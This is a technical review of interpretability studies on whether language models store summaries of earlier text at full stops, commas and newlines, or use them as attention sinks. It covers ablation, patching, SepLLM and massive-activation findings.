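The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other and arranges the products in a grid. If the vector for first place is (1, 0) and the vector for second place is (0, 1), the list "lion, trouble" gives a grid with the vector for "lion" in the first column and the vector for "trouble" in the second. Reversing the list swaps the columns, so the sum preserves the order of the words. The matrix $W$ and the constant $b$ convert the grid into a vector the same size as the model's own vectors.

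The formula worked well when it counted each position from both ends of the text. For complex sentences, it worked much less well with grammatical positions, such as the object of a subordinate clause. The researchers conclude that full stops mainly capture the linear order of the words, which is closer to a transcript than to a summary. When they subtracted the vector for a noun in its position and added the vector for another noun there, the decoder produced the altered text almost as accurately as usual.

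The decoders did better with the approximations than with the real activations, even though they had been trained on the real ones. For complex sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, exact reconstruction rose from 71% with the real activations to 96% with the approximations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real activation contains the same code in an imprecise form, and that the formula removes the imprecision. The part the formula discards may be noise, or it may be something the model needs for other purposes, such as predicting the next token.

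### Earlier text at other tokens

The unpacking test covered only full stops, so it can't show that they hold more than neighbouring tokens. The researchers' follow-up on GPT-OSS suggests that they may not hold more. It covered every token that varied between inputs in six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. The researchers replaced the model's activations for those tokens, at all layers, with approximations and checked whether GPT-OSS still gave the right answer.

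Approximations in which each token encoded only itself did worse than those in which each token also encoded every earlier token. The best of the latter kept average accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. This suggests that in "The spy helped the poet", the second "the" also holds information about "spy" and "helped". A full stop may stand out only because it comes at the end of the sentence. To show that more than position matters, researchers would have to unpack the last noun, or the first word of the next sentence, and get a worse result than with the full stop.

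The follow-up also gives some evidence about which copies of a word the model uses. The researchers changed one word in an input by editing the activations of all the tokens that should hold a trace of it, then tried editing only those at the word's own position. The local edits worked almost as well. They did much worse when the researchers moved a word to a different grammatical position, such as making "polite" describe the subject rather than the object. The researchers conclude that a word's identity is fairly localised in GPT-OSS, while structure is more widely distributed. If so, a full stop may contain a readable copy of "spy" that GPT-OSS hardly uses, because it gets the word from "spy" itself.

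### Deleting punctuation from the prompt

A crude way to test dependence is to delete the punctuation and see how much worse the model does. Razzhigaev and colleagues tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and on BABILong-4k, in which the model must find and combine facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text from books. They also deleted stop words, common function words such as "the" and "and". In another version, they asked GPT-4o to delete only the stop words and punctuation marks it could remove without changing the meaning.

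| Model | Original | No punctuation | No stop words | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.398 | 0.391 | 0.347 | 0.377 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.423 | 0.411 | 0.359 | 0.392 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.430 | 0.419 | 0.365 | 0.403 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.332 | 0.346 |
| **BABILong-4k** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.420 | 0.377 | 0.334 | 0.387 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.373 | 0.322 | 0.324 | 0.312 |
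| Llama-3-8B | 0.388 | 0.359 | 0.331 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.366 | 0.333 | 0.326 | 0.308 |

Deleting punctuation hardly lowers scores on MMLU. Llama-3.2-3B scores 0.148 above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four answers, and it loses 0.007, or about 5% of that margin. Deleting stop words removes about a third of the margin. The loss from deleting punctuation is larger on BABILong, where Llama-3.2-3B falls from 0.420 to 0.377, but deleting stop words still lowers scores more in seven of the eight comparisons.

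The larger losses on BABILong would fit the finding by Tigges and colleagues that Pythia-2.8b relies more on full stops as the relevant phrase gets further away. A simpler explanation is that, without full stops, the facts run into the surrounding novel, which would give a human reader trouble too.

Deleting commas, unlike ablating them, lets the model write the same information to the next word, so deletion may understate how much the model normally relies on commas. It may also overstate that reliance, because text without commas is harder to parse.

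GPT-4o's selective deletions were meant to deal with this second problem, but on BABILong they harmed Mistral and Qwen more than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark did. The full deletion left those models at 0.314 and 0.322. If the drop in scores measured how much storage the model had lost, removing fewer tokens shouldn't have lowered the scores more. GPT-4o may have damaged the long passages in other ways, or patchy deletion may disrupt a model more than uniform deletion.

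### Zeroing full stops and question marks

Research on model internals started with GPT-2 small. In 2024, Chauhan and Geiger fine-tuned it on RuleTaker, a set of small logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", where the answer is always True, False or Unknown. They reported in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* that the model gathers crucial information about facts and rules at full stops.

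Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, extended this work to two larger models, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They fine-tuned all three models on RuleTaker, and accuracy on held-out puzzles reached 96% for GPT-2 and Gemma and 93% for DeepSeek. They then ran two versions of zero ablation, one layer at a time:

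- **Necessity:** set the activations at full stops and the question mark to zero and leave all the others alone. If accuracy collapses, the model needs those tokens at that layer.
- **Sufficiency:** keep only the full stops and the question mark and set everything else to zero. If accuracy holds up, those tokens contain all that the model still needs.

The second version is included partly because a model may use other tokens to make up for a lost full stop, and the necessity test would then miss the full stop's role.

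In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in the last five of 12 layers. In DeepSeek, it was sufficient in the first and last of 24 layers but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17 but not necessary in any of them.

For GPT-2, the researchers also tested the two punctuation marks separately, and the results make the headline figure less impressive. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. It is the first token that can attend to the whole question, and it comes at or near the point where the model has to produce its answer. The information required for the answer should therefore be at that token by the late layers, and the same would probably be true of any other token in that position. Fine-tuning the model on questions without question marks would be a good control.

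The separate results for full stops are more informative about summaries of earlier text. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. Keeping only the full stops was enough at layer 7, and Chauhan and colleagues suggest that their contents pass to the question mark at that layer. On this account, GPT-2 stores facts and rules at full stops in its early layers and later collects them at the question mark.

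### What a zeroed token does

Besides being an unnatural input, a zeroed token doesn't disappear. In Gemma, the step that rescales activations before attention leaves a vector of zeros as it is, so the token's key is zero and its score is zero as well. The exponential of zero is 1, which means that the token still takes attention weight. If one intact full stop has a score of 3 and there are 50 zeroed tokens around it, the full stop gets a weight of only

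$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 50} \approx 0.29.$$

If the other tokens had really been absent, it would have received 1. In GPT-2 the rescaling step also adds a learned constant, so every zeroed token contributes the same irrelevant vector.

The sufficiency test also erases the first token of the prompt, which is an attention sink in many models. Gemma and DeepSeek may therefore fail the test because it disrupts their attention, even if their full stops contain everything needed.

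In GPT-2, keeping only the question mark at layer 4 gave high accuracy, but keeping every token except the full stops gave low accuracy, even though this left the question mark and more of the prompt intact. Chauhan and colleagues propose that the other tokens dilute the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops, and restored one in 15 of the other tokens, then one in five, one in two and four in five. Accuracy fell as the proportion rose. This supports their explanation, but it also means that low accuracy after zeroing need not indicate missing information. It may depend on the mixture of intact and blank tokens.

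### Moving a fact through the first full stop

The researchers also used activation patching, which they call interchange intervention and which replaces activations with ones from another prompt rather than with zeros. In one example, the base prompt begins "Dave is nice." The researchers replace the activation at its first full stop with the one from a second prompt, which begins "Ben is purple." They then ask the model whether Ben is purple. The base prompt doesn't mention Ben, so if the swap makes the model answer "True", the full stop must have supplied both the name and the colour, not just a verdict of true or false.

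The measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the model gives the answer that fits the second prompt. In GPT-2, accuracy peaks at layer 4. The 2025 preprint *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* reports a more abrupt change in DeepSeek, where accuracy stays just above 20%, jumps to around 60% at layer 4, then drops back to 20%. In Gemma, the swap has a negligible effect.

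The researchers also swapped the words of the first sentence without its full stop. In all three models this worked well in the early layers but much less well in later ones. In GPT-2 the decline ends at layer 4, where the full stop has its greatest effect, and DeepSeek has a large drop at the same layer. This suggests that the first few layers copy the fact from the words to the full stop, and later layers read it from there. For GPT-2 this agrees with the zeroing experiment, in which full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4.

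The results don't fully fit the idea that information moves to the full stop and stays there, because a swap no longer works after layer 4. The researchers had expected either swaps to keep working past that layer or accuracy to fall gradually when they zeroed the full stops, but they found neither. The fact may move on to other tokens soon after it reaches the full stop.

Another weakness of the measure is that some of the study's questions test only whether the old information is gone, not whether the new information has arrived. In one example, the correct answer changes from True to Unknown. An intervention that merely destroyed the original fact could produce that answer, so a high score on such questions is not evidence that the replacement carried a usable fact.

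### Why the three models might differ

The preprint offers two explanations for the differences but tests neither. One is the length of text each model can handle. According to the preprint, GPT-2 has the shortest limit, followed by DeepSeek and then Gemma, which would match the order in which dependence on punctuation declines. But its own comparison of the models lists about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. By those figures, DeepSeek should be the least dependent of the three, but Gemma is. The other explanation is that Gemma learned by distillation, which means imitating a larger model's predictions.

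Fine-tuning is at least as plausible a cause of GPT-2's dependence on punctuation, and could account for most of it. The researchers updated all of GPT-2's weights, but for DeepSeek and Gemma they used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training could therefore change GPT-2 more to suit the puzzles. Full stops are also unusually convenient places to store information in RuleTaker, because its sentences are short and each states one fact or rule. All three models answered the puzzles almost at random before fine-tuning, so the researchers had no earlier successful behaviour to compare.

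The models also differ in size, position encoding and training data, and three models are too few to separate the effects of so many differences. The negative result for Gemma also concerns whether the model depends on punctuation tokens, not how much text they hold. McCoy and colleagues could reconstruct sentences from the full stops of a larger, newer Gemma model, so a full stop in the smaller one might well contain a readable sentence that the model doesn't need.

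### Letting a model see only separators at a distance

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SepLLM*, tested sufficiency in a more natural setting. Their aim was to save memory. A model normally keeps the keys and values of every earlier token in a store called the KV cache, which grows with the text. SepLLM keeps them for only three groups:

- the first few tokens of the text, which act as attention sinks
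- separators, such as commas, full stops, colons and newlines
- a fixed number of the most recent tokens

SepLLM lets each token attend only to the first few tokens, earlier separators, and recent tokens. It masks the rest, just as the causal mask hides later tokens. A comma can still attend to the words just before it because they are recent. Much later tokens can get information from those words only through separators or other tokens that are still visible.

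Hiding tokens is a cleaner intervention than zeroing them, because a hidden token takes no weight. The researchers also applied this method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training. The table gives results on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that the model solves after reading eight worked examples. Every restricted version keeps the first three tokens visible.

| Distant tokens kept | Recent tokens kept | Cache used on GSM8K | GSM8K | MMLU |
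|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 100% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| Separators | 256 | 47% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| Every fourth token | 256 | 49% | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| None | 380 | 48% | 70.9% | 63.4% |
| None | 256 | 26% | 69.7% | 62.1% |

The model loses almost nothing on GSM8K when it keeps separators, but it loses five points when it keeps every fourth token instead, despite using slightly more of the cache. Unlike the ablations on film reviews, this comparison usefully controls for position. It could have been fairer still, since every fourth token will often be a noun or part of a word. Given the reconstruction scores in *LLM-Microscope*, a version that keeps determiners and prepositions would be a more interesting baseline.

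Accuracy also depends on the choice of separators. On GSM8K, it was 76.7% with four kinds instead of the usual nine, but fell to 70.7% with only two, although the cache was nearly the same size (38% and 36%).

The results don't show that separators preserve everything in the distant text. When the model keeps 256 recent tokens and no distant separators, it uses 26% of the cache, which implies an average context of about 1,000 tokens. The word problems are only a few sentences long, so the current problem and the model's working will usually be among the 256 recent tokens, and the separators only have to preserve information from the worked examples. Those examples are useful for their method and format, which the model can probably get without recovering every number.

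A better test of detail is to hide a fact in a long text and ask for it later. Chen and colleagues report that SepLLM retrieves the fact in most cases and that a version without distant separators fails. But in the Llama-3 test they left attention unrestricted in the first two and last two layers, so those layers could still attend to the fact directly.

The table also doesn't show that Llama-3 depends on its separators when the words are visible. Showing that would require a necessity test that hides only the separators. When everything is visible, the model may well get most of its information from the words.

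### Training a model to rely on separators

Chen and colleagues also trained models with the restriction in place. Such a model has to store information about distant text in separators because it has few other ways to access it. Its success shows that training can make a model use punctuation as working storage, but not that ordinary training does so.

The researchers trained Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters, from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. The restricted version reached the same training loss as the normal one with 28% less computation. They also tested the models on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a short passage. The normal model scored 33.3%. A version with 64 recent tokens and no distant separators scored 26.7%, and adding the separators raised this to 29.0%, recovering about a third of the lost accuracy. With separators and 128 recent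 tokens, the score was 33.2%, but LAMBADA passages are so short that a window of that size usually covers the whole text.

An existing model can adapt to restricted attention with little fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.6% on GSM8K after 200 steps, compared with 77.3% for the original, and the base version of Llama-3-8B went from 54.4% to 56.0% after 500 steps. These small gains may come from the fine-tuning data, since the original models had no such extra training. The instruction-tuned model needed fewer steps and also did well without any fine-tuning, so Chen and colleagues think its activations were already closer to what the restricted design requires.

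## Aggregation heads and attention sinks: two reasons a delimiter draws attention

SepLLM keeps separators visible because they seem to hold information about the text before them, and keeps the first few tokens because they are attention sinks. In some models, a full stop or newline is also a sink. Heavy attention to a delimiter can therefore mean either that later tokens get a summary from it or that it gives them almost no information. A plot of attention weights looks much the same in both cases.

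### Definitions of a summary and a sink

Suppose a comma is at position $j$ and a head is updating a later token at position $i$. The head copies $a_{ij} W_O v_j$ from the comma. If $\bar{v}$ is the average value vector that the head computes for commas across many texts, this contribution has two parts:

$$a_{ij} W_O v_j = a_{ij} W_O \bar{v} + a_{ij} W_O (v_j - \bar{v})$$

The part with $\bar{v}$ is the same for every comma that gets this weight, and only the other part depends on the text before this comma.

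A comma is a summary token if the text-dependent part is large and changing that part changes the model's output. It is an attention sink if most later tokens give it a large weight regardless of the text, and the text-dependent part is close to zero. The table illustrates both cases with invented numbers, assuming that $W_O$ leaves lengths unchanged.

| Comma | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Difference from average | Total contribution | Text-dependent part |
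|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Sink with a tiny value vector | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| Sink with a fixed value vector | 0.9 | 5 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.018 |

Both sinks receive more attention weight than the summary. Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector corrects this for the sink with a tiny value vector, but not for the sink that adds the same large vector to later tokens in every text. Subtracting the average across texts corrects for both, and mean ablation does this in practice. Mean ablation of the commas in film reviews lowered Pythia-2.8b's accuracy, so at least some of those commas were not sinks.

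*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also defines a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token receives and what it contributes. Its numerical test uses only the attention, counting a token as a sink if the total it receives is more than $\tau$ times the average. Each token gives out weights that add up to 1, so the average total is always 1, and a sink is a token that receives more than $\tau$ tokens' worth of attention. The survey's example value for $\tau$ is 1,000, which means no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could contain a sink.

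Sun and colleagues use a more practical measure in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They take texts of 64 tokens and count a head as having a sink if some token in the first half receives an average weight above 0.3, about 19 times an equal share. The proportion of heads that meet this condition, called the sink ratio, was 46% in the 7-billion-parameter baseline model they trained. This measure also ignores the value vectors, so an early full stop that many heads read for its summary would count as a sink.

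### Gathering at one token and reading at another

An aggregation head copies information from earlier words into the residual stream of a delimiter, such as a comma, which supplies the query. In a later layer, another head copies information from the comma to a later word, and the comma supplies the key and value. In "John hates parties," a head at the comma might give "hates" a weight of 0.6. If "hates" contributes −1 along the direction for attitude and the other words contribute nothing, the comma receives −0.6. If a head in a later layer then gives the comma a weight of 0.5 when updating a later word, "feels", that word receives −0.3.

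When a delimiter summarizes the text before it, the delimiter attends to earlier words and later words attend to the delimiter. An attention sink needs only the attention from later words, so researchers who measure only that attention can't tell the two cases apart.

The sentiment heads in GPT-2 and Pythia are well-documented pairs of this kind. The GPT-2 model fine-tuned on logic puzzles may have another stage, since the question mark appears to collect facts that the full stops have already gathered.

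Models have to learn to aggregate context at delimiters. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced each attention head's output with a prediction based on averages over a large body of text. The prediction depends on which tokens are present, but it uses the same average value vector for every comma. Early in training, the replacement changed the loss (the model's prediction error) by less than 0.01 in Pythia models with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters. At that stage, any information a comma carries about the preceding text hardly affects how well the model predicts.

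Later in training, the same replacement raised the loss by 2.5 to 2.8 in these two models and in OLMo-2-7B. That increase covers all frequent tokens, not just delimiters, and part of it comes from averaging the attention weights. It shows that trained models depend heavily on information specific to each text, but not how much of that information passes through punctuation.

If a comma collects information from the clause before it, the effect of inserting one should depend on its position. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that inserting commas and other function tokens works better at clause boundaries than at regular intervals in every model tested. In LLaMA-3B, at a distance of 50 tokens, inserting them at boundaries moved the target word up 3,294 places in the model's ranking of next tokens, compared with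 280 places for a control.

This is consistent with aggregation, but there are more ordinary explanations. A comma in the middle of a clause is ungrammatical, and that alone may disrupt the model. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, inserted commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007. They did better only in comparison with random tokens, which lowered it by 0.029. The large jump in LLaMA-3B's ranking also came with almost no change in probability, so it involved words to which the model still assigned very low probability.

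### Counting only the attention that matters

Researchers first found empty attention in BERT, which reads text in both directions. BERT's input has a classification token at the start and a separator token at the end of each segment. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, early heads in BERT attend to the classification token, middle heads to the separator, and deep heads to full stops and commas. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention.

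Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied BERT's attention weights by the value vectors in 2020, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The contributions of the separator and of punctuation turned out to be small, as Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, report. Sun and Marasović tried a different correction. If two tokens have the same value vector, moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output. More generally, when a text has more tokens than a value vector has coordinates, many sets of weights give exactly the same result. They split the attention matrix $A$ accordingly:

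$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel} V = 0$$

The rows of $V$ are the value vectors, so $A^{\parallel}$ has no effect on the output. The remaining part, $A^{\perp}$, is the effective attention, the smallest set of weights that gives the same output.

In raw attention maps, heavily attended delimiters appear as vertical stripes. Sun and Marasović counted maps with this pattern using a classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues had built for a 2019 study of BERT. When they switched from raw to effective attention, the share of maps with mainly vertical stripes fell from 31.8% to 13.0% on a paraphrase task and from 35.5% to 13.6% on a sentence-similarity task. The separator and punctuation lost most of their prominence, but the classification token kept its attention, as one would expect if it holds a summary. Using a different correction, Kobayashi and colleagues also found that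 the separator contributed little, but they found the same for the classification token, which should be the clearest summary in BERT.

The one exception was SST-2, where the model classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The separator remained prominent after the correction, and the share of striped maps fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. Pythia-2.8b stores sentiment at commas in reviews from the same collection. Perhaps BERT also stores the reviewer's sentiment at the separator, though the study didn't test this.

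Effective attention is less useful for the models in this literature. In a causal model, the 50th token can attend to only 50 positions. Value vectors in Llama 2 have 128 coordinates, so different weights on those 50 tokens will normally give different outputs, and the method has nothing to remove. It therefore can't correct the attention maps of the short prompts that most experiments use.

### How a delimiter becomes a sink

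Sun and colleagues traced how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. The process starts when a delimiter attends to itself instead of to the words before it.

1. **Self-attention.** Before each attention block, the model rescales every activation to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The embeddings of full stops and newlines line up closely with these factors, so they come out longer than those of other tokens. In the early layers, many heads then give most of the delimiter's attention to the delimiter itself, whatever came before it.
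2. **A fixed output.** A token that attends only to itself receives a fixed transformation of its own activation, so the result hardly depends on the text. The first token of a text is always in this position, because the causal mask hides everything else from it.
3. **Amplification.** This fixed transformation turns the activation towards a particular direction $s$. One or two early feed-forward blocks respond very strongly to that direction and write huge values into a few coordinates. These values are the massive activations.
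4. **Persistence.** The blocks in the middle of the model write values that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activations stay in the residual stream until blocks near the end cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in the seventh of 36 layers and disappear in the last two.
5. **Normalization.** The next time the model rescales the activation, the huge values take up almost all of the standard length. Everything else shrinks, and all tokens with massive activations end up nearly identical.

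The amplification works as a square. For a rescaled activation $\tilde{x}$ close to the direction $s$, the output in one of the affected coordinates is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2$$

where $\lambda$ is an unusually large constant. An activation with half the alignment gets only a quarter of the output. This helps explain why massive activations affect only a few tokens. It also explains why the affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions, since they all respond to almost the same direction.

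Whether a token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on its identity. When placed at the start of a text, 99.65% of the tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary developed them. The same tokens rarely did so elsewhere, and delimiters are the main exception.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, had already found the same kind of origin in Llama 3.1-8B. The massive activation at the start token disappeared when they switched off the feed-forward block in either of the first two layers, but not when they switched off any other single layer.

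Once the sink tokens are nearly identical, so are their keys. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this shared key than to the keys of other words, so the sink gets the largest attention weight in almost any text. In other heads they don't, and attention depends on the meaning of the words. The same token, with the same massive activation, can therefore act as a sink in some heads and not in others.

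### What normalization leaves of the content

Take an activation with 4,096 coordinates, the size used in Llama 2 7B. Suppose one coordinate holds a massive activation of 3,800 and the rest, the ordinary content, have a combined length of 64. The largest value in the baseline model of Sun and colleagues was 3,818, so the example is realistic, although real massive activations occupy several coordinates. Leaving out the learned factors, the rescaling step is

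$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{4096}\;\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} = \frac{64}{\lVert x \rVert}\,x$$

The length of the whole activation is

$$\lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{3800^2 + 64^2} \approx 3800.5$$

The model therefore multiplies every coordinate by 64/3800.5, or about 0.0168. The massive value becomes 64, and the content shrinks from a length of 64 to about 1.08. At an ordinary token, which has no massive activation, the content would keep its full length, so the sink keeps only about 1.7% of the usual content.

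A head that gives this sink an attention weight of 0.9 receives as much content from it as from an ordinary token with a weight of 0.015. The head also receives almost the same input from two sinks with unrelated content, because the cosine similarity between their rescaled activations is 0.9997.

For content of length $c$ and a massive activation of size $S$, the remaining share is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + S^2}}$$

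With $c$ = 64, a value of 500 leaves 13% of the content and a value of 100 leaves 54%. A large coordinate therefore makes a delimiter unreadable only if it is many times larger than everything else combined.

A token can also be a sink without a massive activation. When Sun and colleagues added a second normalization step to each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. A massive activation is good evidence that a delimiter is a sink, but not finding one is weaker evidence that it isn't.

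### Why training produces sinks

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its attention somewhere harmless. Guo and colleagues studied how this develops in a one-layer model trained on strings of characters. After most characters, the next one depended only on the current character. After "t", "e" or a space, the model had to copy the character that came just before it.

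The feed-forward block learned the ordinary transitions, and the attention head learned the copying. Switching off the head ruined the copying but had no effect on the other predictions. After characters that didn't require copying, the head attended to the start token, whose value vector was very small.

The proposed explanation is that two changes reinforce each other. When whatever the head adds makes the prediction worse, training shifts attention to the token with the smallest value vector. Once that token has most of the attention, whatever remains in its value vector worsens the prediction more, so training shrinks it further. In a simplified model, the start token's attention score keeps growing with the logarithm of training time, even after the task is solved. Replacing the softmax with a function that lets all weights be zero prevented the sink from forming.

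If this account is right, the same head in a large model should be active on some inputs and nearly inactive on others. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2-7B. The head attends to relevant tokens in computer code but to sinks in Wikipedia articles. Removing its output clearly raises the loss on code but makes little difference on Wikipedia. Another head in the same layer shows roughly the opposite pattern.

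Delimiters in prose are natural candidates for sinks because they often help little in predicting the next word. After the start token was removed from the toy task, the first character no longer became a sink, and delimiters and the characters that trigger copying seemed to take over. Delimiters therefore look like substitutes for the start token. But in OLMo, which has no start token, the first word of the text usually becomes a sink anyway.

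### Differences between tokens, models and heads

The findings on summaries and sinks seem to conflict only if all delimiters behave alike. In Llama 2-7B and OLMo-7B, Guo and colleagues found two sinks in ordinary prose, the first token and the first delimiter. In Llama 3.1-8B, only the first token was a sink. So even in the older models, a text with 20 sentences may have just one full stop that acts as a sink, and the others could hold summaries.

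Attention sinks are less likely to have interfered with Marks and Tegmark's patching results on truth than with their probing results. When they patched activations in LLaMA-2-13B, two labelled examples came before the statement under test, so its full stop was not the first delimiter in the prompt. In their probing experiments, the model read a single statement, and its full stop was usually the first delimiter.

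Guo and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 differs because its training data contained more code, where delimiters carry a lot of meaning. They estimate that it was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of code, compared with about 0.4 trillion for OLMo and at most 0.16 trillion for Llama 2. But code makes up about 14% of OLMo's training data, closer to Llama 3.1's 17% than to Llama 2's 8%. The models also differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by training otherwise identical models with different amounts of code.

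OLMo's full stops also don't quite match the mechanism in Llama and Qwen. In layer 24, on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the first word and the full stop together receive over 90% of the attention and both have small value vectors, but only the first word has a massive activation. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis on 128 Wikipedia extracts, only the main sink, almost always the first token, had an unusually small value vector. The token with the next most attention received enough to count as a sink, but it may still have passed on information because its value vector was not unusually small.

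In Llama-3.2-3B, Adler and colleagues found that tokens at clause and sentence boundaries receive 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content words. That is far less than a typical sink receives. Boundary tokens also have an ordinary median value in the coordinates where massive activations occur, at 0.71 compared with 0.73 for content words.

Adler and colleagues call these tokens local sink targets, but they found that the tokens attending to them are not the ones that attend to the start token. The boundary tokens are therefore not just substitutes for the start token. One would expect moderate attention from a different set of queries if the boundary tokens held summaries that later tokens used. However, the researchers were looking for the cause of an error in their own predictions and didn't test what information the boundary tokens hold.

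| Model | Delimiters that draw extra attention | Massive activation there? | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | First delimiter | Yes, in some texts | Sink |
| OLMo-7B | First delimiter | No | Sink, perhaps incomplete |
| Llama 3.1-8B | None comparable to the start token | No | Free to hold summaries |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Boundary tokens in general | No | Possibly summaries |

A delimiter's role can also change with depth. Massive activations don't exist in the first few layers, so heads there can read the delimiter normally. In the middle layers, its role depends on whether it has a massive activation. If it does, every head in the layer receives the same rescaled activation, with its content reduced to a percent or two. Some heads may not attend to the token, but none can easily read a summary from it. Without a massive activation, one head can use the delimiter as a sink while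 another reads a summary from it, because each head has its own value matrix.

### Newlines in long lists of numbers

Adding delimiters can improve a model's answers even when they divide the text arbitrarily. In *SepSeq*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models long lists of numbers and replaced every 16th comma or space with a newline, which kept the number of tokens the same. They tested nine models that newer ones have since overtaken, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 51.6% to 69.9%.

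| Task | Ordinary separators | Newline after every 16 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Find the position of the last 1 | 38.8% | 86.6% |
| Count the 1s | 42.7% | 76.7% |
| Find the largest integer | 75.3% | 92.4% |
| Answer questions about share prices | 13.2% | 27.4% |
| Reason about a list of numbers | 36.3% | 36.7% |
| Count the numbers in a string of letters and digits | 81.6% | 81.7% |

The paper attributes the improvement to newlines acting as attention sinks. Later tokens attend more to a newline than to a comma, which leaves less attention for numbers in earlier segments and lets the model focus on the current one. Measurements over ten random trials show both effects.

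The sink can't produce this focus just by taking attention away. In a softmax, the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on their own scores:

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{ik})$$

If a newline takes a fifth of the attention, the weight on a nearby number might fall from 0.020 to 0.016 and the weight on a distant one from 0.010 to 0.008. The nearby number still has twice the weight. For a head to become more local, the attention scores must change, so the newline must alter the activations of the tokens after it. A pure sink is unlikely to do that because it adds the same small vector everywhere.

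There are at least two other explanations. The newlines may divide the numbers into rows, as in a table. If each full row has 16 numbers, a model can count rows to find the position of the last 1, which was the task that improved most. Alternatively, each newline may store a summary of its row, such as the number of 1s, and the model then adds these up. Either explanation would fit the results for model size. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse with newlines, and gains appeared only from 4 billion. Sinks form even in one-layer models, so if a sink were enough, the smallest model should have benefited too.

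A backslash worked as well as a newline on the simpler tasks and somewhat worse on the realistic ones (45.2% against 49.9%). This suggests that clear divisions matter more than any special property of newlines. To test whether a newline stores the count for its row, researchers could copy its activation from a row with three 1s to the newline of a row with seven and see whether the model's total falls by four.

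### Whether a sink can also store information

Some researchers think the same delimiter can be both an aggregator and a sink. *SepSeq* describes its newlines as sinks and cites SepLLM for the idea that separators hold key information from the segment before them. Su and colleagues likewise describe BERT's special tokens first as aggregators of meaning and then as sinks with little meaning. Neither paper tests whether one token is both at once.

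A sink could still accumulate information about the text through all the middle layers, because rescaling shrinks the content only in the copy that goes into each block. In the residual stream itself, the content still has a length of 64, next to the massive value of 3,800. The content would return to its normal proportions once the last blocks cancelled the massive activation, but hardly any attention layers remain by then. In Qwen3 8B, the cancellation takes place in the last two layers, so very few heads could use what the sink had stored.

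A probe doesn't have this limitation, because researchers usually train it on the residual stream before rescaling. But the massive activation varies a little between texts, so it may not cancel completely when they subtract the average for false statements from the average for true ones. A 2% change in a value of 3,800 is 76, more than the length of all the content in the example, so a probe may work better after researchers remove the affected coordinates or scale each one by its usual variation.

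This could explain how probes read a single statement's truth from the full stop after it in LLaMA models, even if that full stop was a sink. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues recovered sentences from full stops in Qwen3-14B, one of the models with massive activations. Decoding a sentence from a full stop shows that the information is there, but the full stop may still be a sink from which the model's own heads get almost none of it.

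The rival view is plausible if it means only that sinks can contain information. The stronger claim, that later heads make substantial use of that information, is hard to reconcile with massive activations of this size. It could still be true of sinks without massive activations, such as the full stop in OLMo.

### Telling the two cases apart

The tests below apply to one delimiter at one layer, since the answer may be different elsewhere in the same model.

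| Test | Result for a summary | Result for a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Place the delimiter after many different texts and compare its value vectors in a head that attends to it | They vary with the text | They are nearly identical or very small |
| See where the delimiter itself attends in earlier layers | To the words before it | Mostly to itself |
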